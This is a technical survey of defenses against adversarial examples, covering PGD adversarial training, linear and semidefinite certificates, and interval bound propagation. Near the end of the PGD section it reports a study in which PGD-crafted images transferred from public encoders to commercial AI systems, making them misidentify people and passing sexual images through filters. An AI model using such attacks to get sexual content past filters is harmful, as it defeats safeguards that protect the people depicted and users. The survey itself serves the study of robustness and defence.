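# Certified defenses and adversarial training against adversarial examples

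## PGD adversarial training and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, get it wrong. In the textbook example, a neural network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network this way to read handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack had altered them.

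The two main defenses against adversarial examples are adversarial training and certified defenses. Adversarial training trains a network on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find, and researchers evaluate the finished network by attacking it again. A certified defense provides a proof that, for a given input, no alteration up to a set size changes the network's answer. The proof holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, but so far certified defenses have reduced accuracy, and the proofs have been hard to obtain for large networks.

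### What the attacker may change

A "slightly" changed version of an input x is usually defined as any x + δ where the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Two measures of size are most common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

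Most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness steps out of 255) and 0.5 in ℓ2. The two are not equally severe, since changing all 3,072 pixel values in an image by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius. Neither norm is a good model of what people notice. Shifting the whole picture sideways by a pixel, for example, is a large change in both. Researchers still use these norms because they can optimise over them and prove things about them.

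Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, because the loss has many separate local peaks within S and climbing one gives no information about the others. The defenses differ mostly in what they use in place of the inner maximum.

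### Training on what PGD finds

Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts in the result of a search. One round of training on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. If the point has left the ball, return it to the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞ this only means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
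4. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at the altered images, and update the weights as in normal training.

Steps 2 and 3 together compute xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), where Π projects the result back onto the ball.

It is not obvious that step 4 makes progress on the min-max problem, since the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Its conditions fail here because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both points and relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

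The network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01, and the CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Standard accuracy is measured on unaltered test images, while empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack. The CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty. The MNIST network had a standard accuracy of 98.8%, and its robust accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from a single start and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. For both networks, robust accuracy fell as the attack used more computation.

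Training on the one-step attack takes much less compute than training on PGD. But at the larger radii, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way learned to handle only that step and had no resistance to PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast training recipe still collapsed in half its runs until its designers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small standard network) correctly classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 images under strong attack. Only multi-step PGD training did better in the comparison, and it took several times as much compute.

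Network size also mattered from the start. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every input under PGD training.

To test whether PGD comes close to the true inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around individual test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also conceded that there could be isolated maxima with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely reach.

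### Attack, truth and bound

That concession matters because of an inequality on which everything later depends:

loss at the attack's output ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

The left half holds because the attack returns one of the allowed points, and the value at any allowed point is at most the maximum. The right half holds because a relaxation is a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball, so the worst case over the relaxation is at least as bad as the true worst case.

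Adversarial training minimises the loss on inputs that an attack finds. This loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can stay high while the lower bound falls. Certified training, as described by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, minimises an upper bound, so the worst-case loss can't exceed the value it reaches. But this bound may be far above the true worst-case loss, and training then penalises the model for errors that no real input causes.

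Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness for one input. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the empirical robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all its results as certified and empirical accuracy, and notes that accuracy under attack can never be below certified accuracy. An image counted in empirical but not certified accuracy either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is robust but the verifier could not prove it. The two totals do not show how many images are of each kind.

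A toy case small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. Take a network with one input x, centre 0 and ε = 1, so that x may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Its margin, the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative margin would mean a wrong answer. One of the two ReLU terms is always zero, so m(x) is just 1.5 − |x|, a tent whose lowest points on the interval are at the two ends, at height 0.5. The network is robust at this radius.

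Start PGD at x = 0.2 with a step of 0.5. The margin falls to the right, so the attack moves to 0.7, then to 1.2, which the projection returns to 1. The margins along the way are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and there the attack stays. It has found the true minimum. (From a start at exactly 0 it would never have moved, because by the usual convention both ReLU terms have zero slope there. This is one reason for the random start.)

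But the run doesn't show that 0.5 is the minimum. A second network could have the same margin everywhere except in a narrow notch around x = −0.5, where the margin drops below zero. PGD from 0.2 would visit the same three points, compute the same three values and end in the same place, even though this network is not robust. Random restarts help in one dimension, where a notch one-twentieth as wide as the interval contains about one in twenty random starts. In 3,072 dimensions, a notch can occupy far too small a share of the ball for random starts to hit. Ruling out such a notch requires an argument that covers the whole interval at once.

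### Defenses that later attacks broke

Over thirty published, peer-reviewed defenses have turned out to be ineffective, according to Nicholas Carlini, Rando and colleagues in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). They cite ten methods for detecting adversarial examples that Carlini and David Wagner evaded in 2017, eight defenses that Anish Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, and thirteen that Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They add that breaking a single defense no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers now target several at once.

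Gowal and colleagues mention obfuscated gradients, a trick that stronger attacks easily get around. It shows how an honest evaluation can go wrong. The defense adds a step, such as rounding or a random transformation of the image, that ruins the gradient. Without a useful gradient, PGD returns an input with a low loss, and the defense looks strong. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation, which restores a usable gradient. In terms of the inequality, the defense lowered the left side without changing the middle.

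Researchers have also begun to automate attacks on defenses. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers, collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 of them, and had AI agents try to break the defenses. In the conference version of the work, their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of these implementations and 87% of a set of simplified versions written as exercises. The best single model named in that version, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Some of the implementations may be weaker than the originals, so breaking one does not prove that the published method is broken. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so 37% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what automated attackers can do today.

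PGD can miss an adversarial example even when the defense is not flawed. Gowal and colleagues show this with an MNIST image of an eight, a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, and a small convolutional network that appeared robust. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no adversarial example, and the network still classified the worst image PGD produced as an eight. Exhaustive search found an image within the limit that the network classified as a two.

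Gowal and colleagues chose that one digit to make a point, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. For one of their own MNIST networks at the same radius, the same PGD attack found errors on 2.11% of test images, while an exact solver could not rule out errors on 2.23%. PGD therefore missed at most 12 images in 10,000. That gap is small, but they had trained this network to be easy to verify. For the networks they trained with PGD, the solver could establish nothing useful within its time limit, so the size of the gap is unknown for the networks where the evidence for robustness comes from attacks.

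### How PGD training has held up

The best argument for PGD training is its track record. The same attackers who broke thirty-odd other defenses have also tested PGD training, and it has kept most of its measured robustness. Gowal and colleagues, who argue for certified training instead, grant that there is strong empirical evidence that PGD-trained networks are robust against many attacks. A plausible reason is that PGD training changes the weights and leaves the gradient usable, so an attack on the trained network can rely on it.

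It has also become harder for a weak defense to appear robust. The common test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the defender to tune, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that moving from a 40-step PGD attack to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by about one percentage point. One would expect such a small drop if the accuracy measured under these attacks were already close to the true robust accuracy, though it doesn't prove this.

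PGD training has also improved with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNet-94-16, a very large network by CIFAR-10 standards, on 500 million samples, mostly images made by generative models. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Seven years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under a weaker attack, with a standard accuracy of 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top RobustBench entry as of July 2026 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a modified network of the same architecture, with 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% standard accuracy. All 98 entries in that category date from 2018 to 2024, so progress at the top seems to have slowed.

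The benchmark may account for part of the slowdown. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%, with human-level performance needing about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their record run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and the exponent is unreliable. They have firmer evidence from the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. When three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions, 727 were invalid because the object was unrecognisable or looked like something else. A perfect score at this radius would therefore require a network to give the original label to images that people also mislabel. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%.

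Robust models have consistently had lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared every RobustBench model with ordinary networks of the same or the closest available architecture. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the robust models were 7.59 points less accurate on average, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they were 17.47 points less accurate. The current record holder is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Comparisons with certified defenses need more care because papers on certified training typically use a seven-layer network, so a 75% result from the larger WideResNet-94-16 reflects its size as well as its method. A 2026 comparison on one shared architecture, discussed with interval bound propagation, separates the effects of size and method.

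PGD training scales on small images in the sense that more compute produces more robustness. Scaling it to large models is harder because, with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working on language and vision-language models already doubt that it is practical for those models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the robustness of large models now in use to altered images as a largely unsolved problem, and its experiments support this. The researchers ran plain PGD on publicly available image encoders and sent the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, without access to those systems' weights. In tests of making models misidentify people and getting sexual images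 past filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

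## Linear and semidefinite certificates

A certificate has to hold at every point in the ball around an image, not just the handful that an attack tests. In 2018 two groups published certificates fast enough to use in training. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses linear programming. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. Both methods compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If that bound is positive against every rival class, the image is certified.

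### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Wong and Kolter start from the set of all outputs that the network can produce for inputs in the ball. Finding the worst point in this set is hard because the set is non-convex. The non-convexity comes from the ReLUs, the only nonlinear part of the network, so the method relaxes each ReLU separately.

Write ẑ for a ReLU's input and z for its output, and suppose that ẑ always lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU either outputs zero over the whole range or passes its input through unchanged, and it needs no relaxation. If the range spans zero, a triangle replaces the bent line:

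z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

The top edge of the triangle joins the two ends of the bent line. The triangle contains every pair (ẑ, z) that the network can produce, along with many that it can't. Finding the smallest margin is now a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints, and each rival class has its own program.

In the one-input example from the previous section, the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1. The top edges of the ReLU triangles give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum. The PGD run also found 0.5 but could not rule out a notch it had missed. The linear bound can, because the network would need extra ReLUs to produce a notch, and the bound would include their triangles.

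### A proof from one backward pass

Running a linear programming solver for every image and every rival class would be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using duality. Multiplying the constraints of a linear program by suitable numbers and adding them gives another inequality that must hold. If this inequality has the form "the margin is at least b", the multipliers are a feasible dual solution and b is a proved bound. The best multipliers give the exact minimum of the program, while worse ones give a lower b, which is a looser but still valid bound. The calculation above used a dual solution that added the inequalities for the two top edges with a multiplier of 1 each.

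So nobody has to solve the program, as long as there is a quick way to find decent multipliers. Wong and Kolter showed that a slightly modified version of backpropagation finds them:

1. Start at the output with the coefficients that define the margin, +1 for the correct class and −1 for the rival.
2. At each linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the transposed weight matrix, as ordinary backpropagation does.
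3. At each ReLU, set the coefficient to zero if the range [l, u] is negative, and keep it if the range is positive. If the range spans zero, multiply the coefficient by u/(u − l). If it is also negative, so that a larger z would hurt the margin, subtract its new size times |l| from the bound.
4. At the input, evaluate the remaining linear function at the original image, including the bias terms collected on the way, and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

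In the example, both ReLUs start with a coefficient of −1. Step 3 halves each coefficient and subtracts 0.5 for each ReLU. At the input, the two halved coefficients have opposite signs and cancel, so the ε term is zero. The bound is again 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5.

The pass needs l and u for every ReLU, which the method computes layer by layer. In the first layer, each ReLU's input is a linear function of the pixels, so its range is its value at the image plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For the second layer, the method treats each unit as the network's output and applies the same bound twice, once for the lowest value and once for the highest. Each later layer uses the ranges from all the layers before it.

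Wong and Kolter also considered getting the ranges with less computation by propagating a separate interval for each unit and ignoring how the units depend on each other. On a small random network whose true output range was 1.81 to 1.85, this method gave −11.68 to 13.47. They set the idea aside, but it later proved useful.

The whole bound, including the ranges, is differentiable, so training can minimise the loss at the worst-case margins instead of the loss at the image. On MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.1, a small convolutional network trained this way had a standard accuracy of 98.2%, an accuracy under PGD of 95.9% and a certified accuracy of 94.2%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures. With ordinary training, the same network scored 98.9%, 18.3% and 0%.

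Robust training reduced accuracy more on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, it lowered standard accuracy from 90.6% to 78.3%, and certified accuracy was 65.5%. Robust training of the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

### Bounding the slope with a semidefinite program

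The semidefinite method bounds how steep the margin can be. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient in the ball, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image, which a defense can make small while leaving the margin steep nearby, so the bound must cover the whole ball.

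For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which hidden units are on. Raghunathan and colleagues give each hidden unit j a number sⱼ between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and each pixel i a number tᵢ between −1 and 1. The largest ℓ1 norm is then at most the maximum of

Σ tᵢ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ

over all choices of s and t, where W holds the weights into the hidden layer and v holds the difference between the two classes' output weights. This step already loses some precision, because it allows on/off patterns that no real input produces.

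The result is a quadratic program that closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a good relaxation that replaces each variable with a unit vector and each product of two variables with a dot product. The matrix of these dot products is positive semidefinite, and optimising over such matrices is a convex problem. Raghunathan and colleagues relax their quadratic program in the same way.

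Duality helps here too. The dual bound is

D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cₖ, 0)

where M is a matrix built from the network's weights, D is its number of rows, λ⁺ is its largest eigenvalue (or zero if that is negative), and c is a vector of free numbers. Any c gives a valid bound. Training adjusts c together with the weights, and each step needs only a top eigenvector, which standard iterative methods find quickly.

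M does not depend on the image, so one program per pair of classes covers every input, or 45 programs for ten digits. For a network trained by another method, each program took about ten minutes to solve. After that, certifying an image takes little more computation than running the network on it, whereas Wong and Kolter's method has to compute new bounds for each image.

In the one-input example, the slope of the margin is s₂ − s₁. Its absolute value is at most 1, and the semidefinite relaxation does not raise this maximum. The margin at the centre is 1.5, so the certificate is 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is again exact.

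### A network has to be trained for its bound

On MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.1, the semidefinite network had a certified accuracy of 65%, compared with 94.2% for Wong and Kolter's convolutional network. That comparison mixes up the bound with the architecture, because the semidefinite method could handle only one hidden layer. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore obtained a network of their own architecture, with 500 hidden units, that Wong and Kolter had trained with the linear bound. They then applied both bounds to both networks:

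| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Linear | 78% | 7% | 74% |

We can learn almost nothing about how robust these networks are from the 1% and 7% bounds. The semidefinite bound proves that the first network is robust on at least 65% of images, so the linear bound undercounts by at least 64 points. For the second network, the linear bound shows that the semidefinite bound undercounts by at least 67 points. A third network of the same size, trained partly on PGD examples, scored 89% under PGD, the best of the three, but its semidefinite certificate was far lower.

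Each bound is tight only in special circumstances, which training can bring about. The linear bound loses precision only at ReLUs whose input range spans zero. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden units in the network trained with the linear bound could switch on or off within the perturbation ball, compared with 75% in the network trained with the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound lets the on/off pattern vary freely, so it bounds the slope over the whole input space and gives a poor certificate to a network that is flat around real digits but steep elsewhere.

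Low certified accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a network is fragile if the network wasn't trained with the bound used to certify it. For the same reason, you generally can't certify a good PGD-trained network afterwards with these bounds. You have to choose the bound before training and accept how training with it changes the network.

### A tighter relaxation for other networks

Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which describes a second semidefinite program. This program works for any number of layers. It uses the fact that z = ReLU(ẑ) is equivalent to z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0. The last condition is quadratic, and the relaxation again replaces products with entries of a positive semidefinite matrix.

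The semidefinite relaxation can be tighter than the triangles because its matrix constrains the hidden units jointly. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the outputs of the hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never sum to more than 2. The triangles treat the units separately once the input is fixed, and allow a sum of 3. The semidefinite relaxation allows 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The triangle is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite relaxation becomes tighter as networks grow. With random weights of ±1 and as many hidden units as inputs, the linear bound grows at least like d² in the number of inputs d, while the semidefinite bound grows at most like d^1.5.

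Raghunathan and colleagues tested the new program on 1,000 MNIST images at ℓ∞ 0.1. It raised certified accuracy from 65% to 80% for the network trained with their first semidefinite bound. For a network trained with a linear bound, it certified 80%, compared with 78% from that bound. The gain was largest for a four-layer network trained without a certificate, on the ordinary loss plus the loss on PGD examples. This network's accuracy under PGD was 91%, and the new program certified 82%, while the linear bound certified nothing.

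Some of the remaining nine points probably reflect real weakness. After the PGD attack, images without a certificate had an average margin of 1.2, compared with 4.5 for certified ones, so a stronger attack might well have succeeded on some of the uncertified images.

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. At that rate, certifying the 1,000 images would take one such machine 17 days, even though the network had only 350 hidden units. In concurrent work, Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake also certified a PGD-trained convolutional network, using an exact solver to certify 92.8% of MNIST images at the same radius.

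The semidefinite relaxation is also usually loose for networks with several hidden layers. Zhang (2020) explained why in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, and proved that the relaxation is generally exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. The proof assumes that the attacker must bring the hidden layer's output close to a chosen target, so it doesn't cover some one-layer problems, such as the two-unit example above.

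### Scaling up the linear bound

The linear bound took less computation, but the amount still grew with the square of the number of hidden units. The exact calculation needs a separate pass for each pixel and for each ReLU whose input range spans zero. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) replaced these passes with a random estimate.

The slow step is computing a sum of absolute values of coefficients. If you multiply each coefficient by an independent random number from the standard Cauchy distribution and add up the results, the total is also Cauchy-distributed, and the median of its absolute value is exactly that sum. A few dozen random vectors can therefore replace thousands of passes, and the computation grows only linearly. This estimate is used in training. The exact bound is practical to compute at test time, so the final certificate is still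 a proof. The same paper extended the method to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets.

This brought certificates to CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a ResNet with 4.2 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 53.9% and a standard accuracy of 68.3%. The previous best certified accuracy was 20%. At the usual radius of 8/255, the same architecture reached 21.8% certified and 28.7% standard accuracy. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was thus lower than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had reached under attack at that radius.

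Making the networks larger did little to help. At 8/255, a network with 2.5 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 16.6%, while one with 215,000 parameters had 20.8%. Wong and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation. The bound subtracts ε times a sum of absolute coefficients, so training on it pushes weights toward zero, more strongly at larger radii. Many filters in their networks became exactly zero, which leaves much of the capacity unused. If this explanation is right, larger networks won't help without a different bound or a different way of training on it.

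Their own remedy was a cascade, a sequence of networks in which each one handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. Cascades raised the reported certified accuracy to 63.6% at 2/255 and 29.1% at 8/255. However, a certificate from one network does not prove that the whole cascade is robust on that image, so the single-network figures are safer to use. An attacker may find an altered version of a certified image that the first network classifies correctly but cannot certify. The cascade then passes that version to the second network, which may misclassify it.

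### The certificate as a detector

Computing certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Wong and Kolter proposed running the certificate at radius ε on the class that the network predicts, and flagging any input that fails. Unlike the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017, this detector provably catches every attack that changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and causes the network to misclassify it. The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class, so the altered image can't be certified at radius ε and the detector flags it.

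The detector also flags clean inputs. It flags at most 5.8% of the MNIST test images on Wong and Kolter's network but at least 98.9% on the ordinarily trained network, so it is useless there.

In *Position*, an ICML 2025 paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues object to certificates as a security measure. One problem, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a network's prediction can be stable even when it is wrong, so an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input.

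This is compatible with the detector's guarantee, because the two claims assume different attackers. An attacker can give an altered image a certificate at radius 0.1 only by moving it more than 0.1, far enough into the wrong class that no boundary is within that distance. The detector's proof holds against an attacker who stays within the radius. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction is constant in that case, but add that it may still be incorrect. If it is, the network was already wrong on the original image, so the attack did not cause the error. They give the example of a classifier that always predicts the same class and so certifies every input. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy would be 10%, since it gets the other nine classes wrong. The objection is therefore a good one against treating a certificate as a sign that an input is genuine when nothing limits the attacker,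 but not against using certified accuracy as a measure.

They also argue that publishing certificates helps attackers, who learn where not to search. This matters mainly for a service that keeps its weights secret but reveals its certified radii, since an attacker with the weights can compute the certificates. Even then, the attacker saves effort but still can't find an adversarial example inside the certified ball.

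The complaint about what users read into a guarantee is harder to answer. The lay summary of *Position* calls it "completely reasonable" to assume that a certifiably robust system needs no further protection, but a user who assumed this would be badly mistaken. Wong and Kolter themselves mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers, neither of which fits in a small ℓ∞ ball. The certification software can also fail. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) found that an earlier certifier wrongly certified any output whose scores were all equal.

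The best reply is to state the guarantee with its norm, radius and false alarm rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its detector rejects inputs with a small margin, because an attacker with a limited ℓ2 budget can't push an image far past the decision boundary. The threshold depends on how fast the network's scores can change. If there is a proven limit on that rate, the detector provably rejects every successful attack within the budget. Ordinary networks have no useful proven limit, so the detector estimates one locally, and the proof then covers only some inputs. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard convolutional network, the detector rejected every successful attack within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of those rejections came with a proof.

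Training also matters for detectors, because it affects how often they raise false alarms. At ℓ2 0.5, one version of the detector refused 93.6% of clean inputs on an ordinary VGG16. PGD adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Refusing a third of clean inputs may be acceptable for a content filter that can send doubtful uploads to human reviewers, but few other systems could tolerate it.

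## Interval bound propagation and its combination with attacks

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues found that training can reshape a network until its interval bounds are tight. Wong and Kolter had earlier set these bounds aside as far too wide, but because of this effect of training, the width matters less than it seems. Gowal and colleagues' method, interval bound propagation (IBP), is still central to the leading methods for training ordinary ReLU networks for ℓ∞ certificates.

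### Passing a box through the network

IBP keeps one interval for each unit. The intervals of a layer form a box, with a centre μ and a half-width r for every unit. At the input, μ is the image and r is ε for each pixel. The box then passes through the network in three steps:

1. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed.
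2. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval.
3. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. These are the worst-case scores.

Merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that defines the margin makes the bound slightly tighter. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

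The training loss mixes ordinary and worst-case scores:

L = κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then slowly lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that it needs the gradual increase in ε.

In the one-input example, where the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 1. IBP therefore computes a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and can't certify the network, although the true minimum is 0.5. The two ReLUs never output 1 together, because one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. IBP misses this because it bounds each ReLU separately. The triangles in the previous section kept the connection between the two outputs.

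IBP would certify this network only if the constant were above 2 instead of 1.5, even though any constant above 1 makes it robust. Training can't simply raise the constant, because a larger constant favours one class and so lowers the other class's margin on its own images. It can shrink the weights instead. If both ReLU terms have a weight s, the true minimum is 1.5 − s and the interval bound is 1.5 − 2s. The network is robust for any s below 1.5, but IBP certifies it only for s below 0.75. Interval training therefore limits the network's response to its input to half of what robustness would allow. A real network with weaker responses separates fewer images correctly, which is why interval training lowers standard accuracy.

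### The first interval-trained networks

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for the best single network of Wong and colleagues. IBP's standard accuracy was 49.49%. At 2/255, the linear bound gave a higher certified accuracy than IBP, 53.89% compared with 50.02%.

Gowal and colleagues computed the IBP figures with an exact solver, and counted an image as not robust if the solver timed out. Interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of images at 8/255 and 44.12% at 2/255. At 8/255, then, training had made these crude bounds almost as informative as an exact solver.

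IBP was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with seven-step PGD and about 120 with Wong and colleagues' method. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network with 230,000 hidden units, about five times as many as the linear bound allowed them.

They also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. At ε = 1/255, the interval-trained network had a standard accuracy of 15.96%, an accuracy under PGD of 9.12% and a certified accuracy of 6.13%. A PGD-trained network had a standard accuracy of 48.48% and an accuracy under PGD of 29.97%, nearly twice the interval-trained network's standard accuracy.

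### Why the loosest bound trains best

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on intervals. This is unexpected because linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which penalise a network for fewer errors that no real input causes. The paper cites two explanations.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to optimisation, because tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For example, the widely used linear bound CROWN places one of two lines below each ReLU, whichever fits the unit's range better. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights because they depend only on sums, absolute values and ReLUs.

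Yuhao Mao and colleagues (2024) found that interval training makes a network's boxes tight, while training on other bounds does not. The box in the one-input example is loose because two units respond to the same input in opposite directions. Removing the second unit changes the margin to 1.5 − ReLU(x), and the interval bound of 0.5 is then exact. A network without such opposing units is easy to certify, but it can represent fewer functions.

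### Mixing an attack with an interval

Since PGD training underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, later methods train on something in between. A coefficient α sets the balance: α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives IBP. Three such losses are common:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α) · (loss at the attack) + α · (interval loss).
- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same way and then computes the loss from the result.
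- SABR runs an attack and passes a small box through the network, placed around the point the attack found but still inside the original ball. Here α is the size of the small box relative to the full one.

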